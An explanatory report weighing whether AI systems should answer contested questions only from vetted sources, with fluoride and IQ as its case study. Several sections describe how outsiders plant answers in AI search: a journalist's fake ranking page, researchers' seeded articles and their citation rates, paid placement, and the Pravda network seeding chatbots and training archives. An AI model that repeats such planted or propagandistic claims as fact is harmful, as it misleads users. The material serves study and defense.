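# Should AI systems be restricted to curated sources on contested questions?

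## What it means to restrict an AI system's sources

Chatbots and other AI systems answer questions on which the public disagrees, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether a country should join the European Union. Some answer these questions only from sources approved in advance. Others search the whole web and choose which pages to rely on as they go. Most people who debate which design is better hold one of three positions: restrict the system to approved sources, leave its sources open, or let it read everything but give better sources more weight and label them for the reader.

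In this report, a contested question is one on which a substantial part of the public disagrees, whether or not experts do. Curated or vetted sources are those that someone has approved in advance, by a standard that may or may not be public.

A developer can restrict a model's sources by removing a website from the text the model learns from, keeping the website out of the search results, or telling the model not to repeat the website's content. An argument that holds for one of these methods can fail for another, so it helps to begin with how information reaches the model.

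### Training text and retrieved documents

These systems run on a language model, which can get a fact in two ways. One is training, in which the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, the training corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Much of the text's content ends up in those numbers, though not as a copy that anyone could look up. Afterwards the model can name the capital of Iceland without consulting a source, but it usually cannot trace the fact to a page, and it has learned nothing written after the developer collected the corpus.

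The other way is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software fetches documents and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. The documents may come from an archive that an institution maintains or from a live web search.

Most answers that use retrieval combine the retrieved text with what the model learned in training. A model given three fetched pages still relies on its training to interpret them, and it may also use that training to fill gaps in the pages without marking which parts of the answer came from them.

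### Three places to put a restriction

**Corpus filtering** is the earliest restriction. The developer removes text from the training corpus by site, subject, or quality score before the model learns from it. Only this restriction changes what the model has learned. The developer cannot lift it for one user or one question, and has to retrain the model to undo it. The model can still encounter the removed material through a search tool or an article that a user pastes in. Removing the sites that make a claim also leaves the claim in the corpus on other pages that report or rebut it.

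A **retrieval allowlist** is a list of the only sites or documents that the system may fetch or cite. (A blocklist instead admits everything except the named sites.) A developer can change an allowlist in a minute, and an outsider who has the list can check the citations against it. But the list restricts only what the model reads while answering, not what it learned in training. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the standard settings also leave it to the model whether to search. When it doesn't search, the whole answer comes from its training.

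Approved sites may also lack the answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built an allowlist of 1,397 web domains for checking AI answers in Japanese. They included a domain only if an outside institution, such as the registry that issues government addresses or the national association of newspaper publishers, had already vetted it in some way. Annotators then tried to settle 1,913 claims using pages from those domains. They had pages for all but two of the claims but could neither confirm nor refute 29% of them. Some of these failures probably came from the search rather than the list, because the researchers left out PDF files and kept at most ten pages per claim.

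An **answer rule** is an instruction about what the system may say or must decline to say, whatever its sources contain. For example, it might bar the system from recommending a political party, or allow it to give only the health ministry's position on vaccines. Unlike an allowlist, it applies to material from the model's memory as well as material from search. It can fail because the model has to recognise that a question falls under the rule, however the question is worded, and then follow the rule. A rule can restrict what the model says, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned and cannot look up. If instructed to state such a fact, the model may well invent something.

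### Enforced lists and lists that a prompt merely names

The large AI companies now offer allowlists as a standard setting. OpenAI lets developers name up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones for its web search tool, and naming a domain also covers its subdomains. The sample list in its documentation, for a question about a diabetes drug, allows PubMed (the US index of medical papers), a register of clinical trials, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic offers the same two settings for its Claude models but accepts only one per request. Google Cloud, which also sells access to Claude, says the allowed list "excludes everything except the specified domains". Anthropic also lets administrators turn web search on or off for a whole organisation.

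With a setting of this kind, software excludes pages before the model sees them. A developer can also write the list into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, and ask the model to prefer those sites, but this has much less effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a list, using a public service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. The researchers put 287 questions to the same Google model twice, once with a list of trusted domains in the prompt and once with that part of the prompt removed. Listed domains received 21% of the 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of the 1,330 citations without it.

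The list had some effect, but about four in five citations still went to sources outside it. The prompt asked for a preference, and one that said "cite nothing else" might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one. They also note that they were measuring compliance, and that a page off the list may be sound. Still, an institution that announces "our assistant uses trusted sources" based only on a paragraph in a prompt is promising something it does not control.

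The same difference between settings and instructions applies to search as a whole. In OpenAI's tools for building agents, a developer who leaves out the search tool cannot turn it on by asking for a search in the prompt.

Enforcement of a source restriction can also fail. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the model's sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one person's report about a blocklist and one small model, so it isn't evidence that allowlists fail at the same rate, but it is a reason to check. The place to check is the full record of addresses the model consulted, which OpenAI's search tool can return and which is usually longer than the list of citations a reader sees.

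### Who sets the restriction

The same list of approved sources has different effects depending on who imposes it. A state can impose one by law on every provider in its territory, or it can choose the sources only for its own information service. A company can build one into a product that millions of people use. An institution such as a hospital or a university can limit the assistant on its own website, and a visitor who finds it too narrow can look elsewhere. A user can also ask for answers from medical journals only.

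These cases differ in whether the person asking knows about the limit and can lift it. A user who sets the limit has agreed to it, so it isn't epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without their consent to help them form truer beliefs. Yet limits that users set themselves are the hardest kind to find. The domain settings above are for developers and administrators, and Einarsson and colleagues note that few mainstream systems let a user choose, before asking, which sites an answer may draw on.

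### Four kinds of contested question

Contested questions also differ among themselves, in ways that change what a restriction does to them.

Some contested questions are settled among experts but still disputed by the public. The standard example is whether human activity is warming the climate. Any reasonable list of scientific sources leads to about the same answer on such a question, so restricting an AI system to one of these lists excludes little expert opinion.

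On other questions, experts disagree. A short list may then include only one side's sources, in which case whoever chose the list has also decided the answer, possibly without realising it.

A dispute can also persist because people want different things. Whether a town should add fluoride to its water depends partly on how fluoride affects teeth and partly on whether a council may treat everyone's water when some residents object. Vetted sources can inform the question about teeth, but even the best source can't settle whether the council may override those residents.

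Finally, some questions are too recent for a reliable record to exist. Approved bodies tend to publish slowly, which leaves a data void, where unreliable sources dominate the search results because reliable ones have published little on the topic. Many questions also have answers that change. Niwa and colleagues examined 85 questions that grew out of misleading claims on Japanese social media and judged that the answers to 46% of them could change over time, for instance when a company changed a policy or a regulator acted. A system restricted to an allowlist may give an outdated answer to such questions.

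### Does fluoride in drinking water lower children's IQ?

Fluoride is one topic that contains all of these kinds at once. Many towns add it to their water to prevent tooth decay. The US Public Health Service recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and some groundwater naturally contains much more. People usually ask about fluoride without specifying the dose, but the answer depends mostly on it.

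The US National Toxicology Program's *Fluoride Exposure* page summarises the review that started much of the present argument. In August 2024 the program, a federal body that assesses toxic substances, concluded with "moderate confidence" (the second of its four grades) that higher exposures, such as water with more than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride, are associated with lower IQ in children. It found too little data to say whether 0.7 mg/L has any effect. Most of the evidence came from other countries, such as China, India, Mexico and Canada, and the program states that such an association does not prove cause and effect.

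European and Canadian reviewers reached similar conclusions. In its *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* (2025), the European Food Safety Authority examined the reliable studies that had followed children over time at 0.7 to 1.4 mg/L. Two indicated a link with lower IQ and two did not. The authority called this evidence inconsistent and noted that a loss of 1 to 4 points could come from other regional differences, such as parents' education. An expert panel for Health Canada agreed in 2024 that effects on children's cognition are a concern, but declined to recommend a limit based on them because the evidence at low doses was too uncertain.

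The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not finished its own review of fluoride. In *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment*, Dishaw, Austin and colleagues (2026) accept on the agency's behalf that harm to brain development is a well-established effect of fluoride, but add that this does not mean it happens at every dose. The agency has yet to work out the dose at which it does. The legal maximum is still the 4.0 mg/L set in 1986, according to EPA's *Fluoride in Drinking Water* page.

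The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's statement on fluoridation, as of June 2026, gives a different impression. It says that expert panels "have not found convincing scientific evidence" linking fluoridated water with low intelligence, and it does not mention the toxicology program's review. The American Dental Association's *New Studies Reaffirm Fluoride Safety and Benefits* (2026) goes further and states that fluoridation is not linked to lower IQ.

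Suppose a system could use only one of these bodies as its source, and a parent asked it whether fluoride harms children's brains. Using the EPA protocol, it would answer that fluoride can harm a child's developing brain, at a dose the agency has not yet determined. Using CDC, it would answer that there is no convincing evidence of harm. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, since CDC is writing about fluoridated water and the EPA about fluoride at any dose, but the parent would hear only a yes or a no. The system could explain why the answers differ only if its source gave the doses, as the toxicology program and the European authority do.

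Neither research nor the courts have since resolved the uncertainty about low doses. Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026), in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, compared historical fluoridation records in Wisconsin with school-age test scores and found no evidence of lower IQ, though they inferred each person's exposure from those records rather than measuring it. By contrast, HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* describes a study of more than 2,500 US children in which higher exposure before birth was associated with lower scores on fluid cognition, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In May 2026, an appeals court threw out an order that the EPA regulate fluoridation, but it did not decide whether 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates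 Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains.

If a developer filters the training corpus so that its only sources on fluoride are the CDC and dental associations, the model learns that fluoridation is safe but learns nothing of the National Toxicology Program's 2024 review. When asked what the review found, the model has no answer or makes one up. With a search tool, it can find the review within seconds. An unfiltered corpus that ended before August 2024 would also lack the review.

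An allowlist gives odder results. If a developer reused OpenAI's sample list for this question, the model could consult CDC's statement but not the websites of the toxicology program, the EPA or the European authority, because none of them is on the list. PubMed would still supply abstracts, including one for the meta-analysis of children's IQ that the program's researchers published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2025. The parent's answer would then depend on whether the model relied more on CDC's statement or the journal abstract, and on how much it had retained from training about the review that the list excluded. This general list of respectable health sites tilts the available sources toward one side of the fluoride question, though nobody drew it up with fluoride in mind.

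The problem with an answer rule is its wording. A model told to "give only the position of the national public health agency" will give the CDC's answer even if it has access to the 2024 review. That may not harm a parent whose tap water contains 0.7 mg/L of fluoride. But federal law does not regulate small private wells, and a pregnant person whose well water contains 2 mg/L is above the level at which the toxicology program and the European authority both see an association with lower IQ. The model would reassure that person if its rule were written for fluoridated town water or deferred to the EPA's legal limit of 4.0 mg/L.

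## The case for answering only from vetted sources

Supporters of restriction start from the fact that most people can't check most of what they believe about fluoride, vaccines or the climate, so they have to rely on someone. They add that giving every side a hearing misrepresents evidence that points mostly one way, and that anyone with a website can plant text for a chatbot to find. The three arguments are independent and support different restrictions.

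### Readers who can't check the experts

The case for vetted sources starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's argument in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that it is often more rational for a layperson to defer to someone who has investigated the question than to reason it out alone. A parent who wanted to find out unaided whether fluoride lowers IQ, for example, would have to read the studies, judge how well each one measured exposure, and decide whether it allowed properly for differences such as parents' education. Few parents have the training, and nobody has the time to do this for every subject. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it.

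The layperson still has to choose whom to defer to. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot follow the technical argument. The novice can consider how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree, what credentials each one has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Goldman warned against only counting how many people agree, because followers who believe whatever a guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

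A chatbot hides many of the signs people use to judge a source. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that a traditional search engine returns a list of links that users can inspect and compare. AI search instead selects the sources and writes the answer before the user sees any of them. Someone looking at ten links could tell that one came from a university and another from a shop selling supplements. With a chatbot, they get a few paragraphs in an even tone, with citations they may not open.

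In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) examined five ways people judge claims they read online and found that chatbots interfere with all of them to some degree. Readers can no longer treat an expert's style as a sign of expertise, because a model can write in that style about anything. They also cannot safely test a chatbot on what they already know and then trust it slightly beyond that. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science but then got a closely related thesis badly wrong. A chatbot has no authority of its own, and consulting a second one adds little. Readers can still reject an obviously absurd answer, but a plausible one might be a guess.

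Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT that answered without looking anything up. Current models answer more questions correctly. They also usually cite pages, which gives readers back some of the ability to check sources that they had with a list of links, but a wrong answer still looks much like a right one.

The argument for restriction is that laypeople cannot check expert claims, so they must rely on signs of expertise, which a chatbot's answer hides or imitates. People who are competent to judge sources can do so in advance. On this view, a chatbot should therefore answer only from sources they have approved, so that its users can rely on that approval.

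The first two premises are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion than supporters want. Approval covers the documents, not the sentences the model writes from them. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. An allowlist does not fix this problem. A competent judge could also pass on a verdict by labelling sources instead of removing them, provided that users read the labels. And when experts disagree, Goldman's novice at least knows that they do, whereas a short list can settle the dispute before the novice hears of it. Settling it that way needs a further justification, which Goldman offered elsewhere in a defence of epistemic paternalism.

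### When equal space misleads

The second argument is that a system that gathers "perspectives" from the web can make a fringe view look like half of an unsettled debate, even when nearly all the evidence favours one answer. The amount of web text supporting a view depends on who wants to write, but readers tend to take the space each side receives as a rough guide to how much evidence it has.

The standard evidence comes from newspapers. In "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading US papers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it, even though scientific assessments in those years increasingly supported the human contribution. By following the professional rule of reporting both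 sides, the reporters gave their readers a false picture of the science.

Chatbots sometimes present propaganda as one of several competing accounts. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined 30 chatbot answers that cited the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Kremlin propaganda, but did not endorse its false claims. About a third presented the network's stories as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

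The newspaper study complicates the case for an allowlist, though, because the false balance came from reputable outlets. The four papers were *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and almost any list of approved news sources would include them. To exclude false balance, a developer would have to approve only scientific assessments or write an answer rule requiring the model to report how the evidence divides, and the rule would work without restricting what the model reads.

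The argument also applies only where the evidence favors one side. The studies of low-dose fluoride that the European Food Safety Authority judged reliable were evenly split, so an answer that gives both findings equal space is accurate. The argument does not apply to disagreement over whether a council may add fluoride to everyone's water, because that question has no balance of evidence to misstate.

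### How easily outsiders can plant an answer

The third argument, which has the most recent evidence behind it, is that someone with a motive to influence a chatbot's answer can write part of it. A chatbot that searches the web can use whatever it finds, and almost anyone can publish there.

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted a page on a little-visited personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim as fact, Futurism reports. Other chatbots sometimes flagged the page as a possible joke, until Germain added that it was not satire.

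Germain had picked an easy target, a topic with no rival pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no measurable interest in it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a page claiming the title, the AI tool kept naming Germain. Germain attributed this to the several other pages that by then repeated the original claim, including the BBC article that exposed it as false. In a more serious case than this joke, Germain also found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of a medical product.

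Liu and colleagues measured the same weakness on a larger scale. In March 2026 they asked ten Chinese and English AI search services a fixed set of questions and collected 17,211 citations. Just 20 sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of each service's citations. Google's AI and Grok cited Reddit most often, while Perplexity cited YouTube most often. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, both steps were at most moderately difficult.

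In April, the researchers posted 27 articles on nine platforms and queried all ten services for a week. The articles covered a concept and a product that the researchers had invented, and a matter of opinion that people were already debating. Eight services cited the articles on the invented concept. The table counts each service's answers from the day it first cited one of the articles on that topic. A planted phrase or number in an answer shows that the article influenced the text as well as the citations.

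| Topic | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers containing a planted phrase or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debated opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Of these topics, the debated opinion is the closest to a contested question, and the planted wording appeared in only 3 of 85 answers about it. The topics also differed in other ways, so existing debate may not explain the whole gap. But Germain's test also suggests that planting an answer is easiest where nobody else has written one.

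The choice of platform also mattered. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the services often cited appeared before its counterpart on one they rarely or never cited. One self-hosted blog received no citations in a week even after 40 posts, which suggests that Germain's success with a personal site was partly luck. Professionals already sell this kind of placement. For $14, a vendor put 13 posts about a fictitious research method on five platforms in 28 minutes, and within an hour the Chinese chatbot Doubao had cited one of them.

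Governments can afford to publish disinformation on a large scale. The Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 across some 150 sites, but one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month, which suggests that the network writes more for search engines and AI models than for people. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). Its analysts asked about each claim neutrally, then as though it were true, then as someone trying to produce disinformation would. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it, and the rest gave no real answer. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons,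 although he had not banned it.

That headline figure probably overstates what ordinary users would see. A third of the prompts came from the would-be propagandist, and NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution about it. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the result, since when it published the audit it launched a service to protect AI models from such campaigns.

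Russia is not the only state involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank, funded with Israeli government money, that published more than half a million words in nine days to try to influence chatbots.

These campaigns give supporters a good reason to prefer an allowlist to a blocklist. NewsGuard observes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, so a developer who blocks every known site today may face new ones tomorrow. An allowlist excludes new sites before anyone discovers them. It also excludes the open publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues used. And it deals with Goldman's guru problem, because the network's 150 sites all repeat material from the same few originators, but a system that counts sites would treat them as many independent voices.

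An allowlist still has gaps. Pravda sites have turned up as references on Wikipedia, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), so an approved site that anyone can edit may pass their claims on. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.)

An allowlist also does not affect the training corpus, so only filtering that corpus could stop a model from learning the network's claims in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month. The researchers could not test whether a model had absorbed those pages, because the training data of the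 Meta model they used ended in 2023. But when they gave it the first sentence of an older article by the Russian state outlet RT, about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

### Poisoning or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that propagandists have had much success. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions repeatedly from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five were about details that only Pravda sites had reported, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia.

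Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. None of those citations came in answers to the broad questions about well-known claims, where they should also have appeared if the network had corrupted the models generally. They appeared when a user asked about something so obscure that no reliable outlet had covered it. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids.

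Their sample was small, as they acknowledge, and the models are now old. The two explanations are also less opposed than the paper's title suggests, because a propagandist can look for voids or create them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting voids. Alyukov and colleagues thought this unlikely for Pravda, which copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it. Liu and colleagues did create a void, though, by inventing a concept and then writing the only articles about it.

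When few reliable sources cover a claim, an allowlist keeps out bad sources but supplies nothing in their place. At best, the system can say that it found no reliable information. That is a good answer if the claim is made up, but a poor one if someone has already investigated it on a site that isn't on the list. Mike Caulfield, a researcher on digital literacy, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only refutation was in Turkish. A chatbot with access to the open web found the refutation and summarised it in English, but one limited to approved English-language sites would have missed it.

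Another option is to publish accurate pages where credible coverage is missing. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a study by the political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack and others, which looked at false stories that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result suggests that a single accurate page can help even if nobody removes the false ones.

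### Chatbots against search engines

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots gave 180 answers, and the search engines returned 120 pages of results.

The chatbots refuted the false story in about three-quarters of their answers. By Abu-Fadel's count, they didn't challenge it at all in 12 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 pages, or 15%, though NPR scored them leniently: a page passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

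This result weakens one argument for restriction, that a traditional list of links is safer than a chatbot. On these stories, a user who read only the chatbot's answer was less likely to meet the falsehood unchallenged than one who searched, even though the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines did. Citing a bad source is different from being fooled by it, since a chatbot may cite a state outlet to identify it as one. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to originate with Chinese state media. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a figure that should be read with this distinction in mind, a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, that 57% of AI responses contained state-aligned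 propaganda.

But NPR did not test a chatbot limited to approved sources, so its results can't show that an open one is better. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to refute the story than in those that refuted it, as a supporter of restriction would predict. NPR's questions were also all in English. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin about a petition to impeach the same president, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

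### Where the case holds

The case for restriction is strongest when a question has a substantial expert literature, a wrong answer could do serious harm, and someone has a reason to plant a false one. Whether a medical device works is a good example. Patients can't check the trials themselves, the manufacturer may have published a flattering study on its own site, and the approved sources probably have an answer. An allowlist of medical journals and regulators excludes little useful information here and blocks most low-effort manipulation.

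The case for restriction is weaker on famous disputes that experts have settled, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Hardwig's argument and the false-balance argument still fully apply, but so many pages explain the evidence that an open system rarely needs protecting. The well-known Kremlin claims in the study by Alyukov and colleagues were disputes of this kind, and no chatbot cited a Pravda site on any of them. Restriction would do little good or harm on such questions.

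Dependence on experts is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't justify consulting only some of them when they disagree. Supporters of restriction need a list broad enough to include both camps, and someone who can recognize that there are two camps. The arguments for restriction hardly apply to questions of value.

News and obscure claims are the hardest case, since manipulation works best there and approved sources have the least to offer. NewsGuard's audits give a rough idea of the tradeoff. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports, they went from declining 31% of the questions to declining none, as they began to search the live web. If every other answer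 was a refutation, as in NewsGuard's scoring of the Pravda audit, then correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. In that case, searching the open web replaced refusals with true and false answers in roughly equal amounts. A developer who expects users to act on a false answer, by taking a drug or staying away from a polling station, has good reason to prefer that the chatbot decline to answer.

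## The case for leaving sources open

Opponents of restriction argue that whoever approves the sources can be wrong, and that a system limited to approved sources is unlikely to detect the error. They can accept that the web is full of planted pages and that most people can't check what experts tell them. The classic statement of their argument is chapter II of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

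### Mill's argument

Mill was writing against governments and a public that punished religious dissent. An allowlist punishes nobody, and the authors it excludes can still publish. But Mill objected to deciding a question for other people "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side", and that objection applies to a list that users don't know about or can't turn off, though not to one they chose.

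The argument considers three possibilities, the first being that the rejected view may be true. People who silence it rely on their own certainty, and people have often been certain of things that turned out to be false. Mill anticipates the reply that governments act on fallible judgment whenever they levy a tax or fight a war. He answers that we may act on a belief because others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. Someone who prevents others from trying to refute it loses that justification. Calling the view harmful instead of false does not help, since people can also dispute whether a belief does harm, and the answer depends partly on whether it is true.

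More often, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth, and the unpopular view supplies what the accepted one leaves out. A campaigner who says fluoridated town water damages children's brains goes beyond the evidence, but is pointing towards the association between higher fluoride doses and lower IQ, which the CDC's statement omits.

Even if the accepted view is entirely true, Mill argues, people who never hear it challenged hold it as "a dead dogma". They can't defend it, and they may drop it at the first plausible objection. He writes that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill exempts mathematics, where there is nothing to say on the wrong side. On other subjects, he argues, people need to hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, not just from a teacher who summarizes it with the refutation attached.

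The argument does not depend on truth winning by itself. Mill calls that idea a "pleasant falsehood" and lists religious movements that persecution wiped out. He also accepts that ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge a matter that isn't self-evident, so Hardwig's point about dependence on experts does not defeat the argument. Laypeople who defer to experts still need some assurance that the experts have answered the objections, and they can't have it if nobody may state them.

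### Never reading a view, and reading it but rejecting it

If an excluded view is true, a system that never reads it cannot discover this, and the people who maintain the list have to make any correction. If the view is partly true, the system cannot separate the true part from the rest. If the view is false, the system can explain why only if an approved source rebuts it, and the user then gets the second-hand version of the view that Mill thought inadequate.

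A system that reads the view before rejecting it is much better placed, because new evidence can change its verdict. It can also keep whatever part of the view is sound, provided that it judges individual claims and doesn't dismiss a page because of its publisher. But the worry about dead dogma remains, because it concerns the reader's understanding, not the system's. A chatbot may read twenty pages on each side and then tell the user that the claim is false without explaining why. To meet Mill's standard, it would have to state the objection in its strongest form, answer it, and link to someone who holds it.

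Restricting what a model may say can cancel the benefit of letting it read everything. If it must give only the health agency's position, opposing studies can't affect what it tells the user, even if they were in its training data and search results. This is close to what Mill called assuming an opinion's truth "for the purpose of not permitting its refutation".

Mill also describes a compromise that resembles a curated chatbot. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books so that they could answer them, while laypeople needed special permission that was hard to get. Similarly, an institution's experts might read everything and then approve a short list of sources for the public's assistant. Mill objected that the Church's practice gave the few a better education than the many, and that in practice nobody can keep from the public what the experts are reading. The practical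 objection has more force now. A parent who asks a chatbot about fluoride may be asking because they just saw an alarming claim about it elsewhere.

### The argument from total evidence

Mill's argument is about discussion, but a related argument about justification applies even to someone reasoning alone. In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the principle that how strongly a person should believe something depends on all the relevant evidence they have, not on a selection from it.

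A small calculation shows why selection matters. Suppose a system starts out undecided about whether low doses of fluoride reduce IQ. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a study is twice as likely to report a link if the effect is real, and twice as likely to report none if it isn't. The European authority's four low-dose studies are split two against two, so they cancel out and the system should stay undecided. If its allowlist happened to omit the two that reported a link, the system would put the odds at four to one against an effect. Its arithmetic would be correct, and it couldn't tell from the two remaining studies that any were missing.

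The statistician I. J. Good justified the principle on practical grounds in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). He proved that when evidence takes no money, time or effort to gather, someone who will use it sensibly can expect to do at least as well by looking at it as by ignoring it. After looking, they can still make their original choice, and they will switch only if the evidence makes another choice better.

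A restricted system can avoid some false claims by stating its limits. "The CDC has found no convincing evidence" is a true report even if other evidence exists. But the system can't assess how well that conclusion holds up against evidence outside its sources, which is what the parent wants to know. It also can't help a user who has already come across an excluded claim. If someone asks a CDC-only chatbot about the federal review that linked fluoride to lower IQ, the chatbot can only repeat the CDC's position or admit that it has no information. Either reply may look like concealment to someone who has the review open.

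Supporters of restriction can fairly reply, in partial answer to this, that the people who compile a list may already have weighed the wider evidence, and that a system relying on the list benefits from their work. How much it benefits depends on what is on the list. The National Toxicology Program's review reports studies that point in both directions and gives a confidence rating for its conclusions, so a system limited to such reviews would lose little. A system limited to position statements would lose more, because they give the conclusion and leave out most of what went into it.

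The principle also applies only to relevant evidence. If a propaganda network would publish a story whether or not it was true, the story's appearance is no evidence about whether it is true, and leaving it out loses no relevant evidence. But an allowlist excludes whole sites, so it can't be used to judge each story separately.

### What Anthropic and xAI ask of their models

Two AI developers have written a version of this position into the instructions for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to be as confident as the evidence and sound reasoning warrant, even if that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

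The constitution does not tell Claude to believe everything on the web. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics and wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. Anthropic also says that it may give Claude guidance on how much weight to give search results of differing reliability, and that it may not publish all such guidance. Businesses that build on Claude can confine it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions, so a hospital can still run a restricted assistant.

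xAI, the maker of Grok, which now goes by SpaceXAI, went further by singling out one kind of source for suspicion. In spring 2025 it warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). That July it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. An unofficial copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), extends the presumption of bias to users of X, the social network that Elon Musk owns. For contentious topics, xAI also told Grok to look for sources representing every party to the dispute, as The Decoder reports.

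xAI's policy presumed that the media are biased, which is a way of weighting sources, so it was never purely open. Small changes in the wording also had large effects. On July 8, 2025, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders. The Decoder reported that by July 11, when xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", it was calling the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff". Between those dates, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and briefly withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness.

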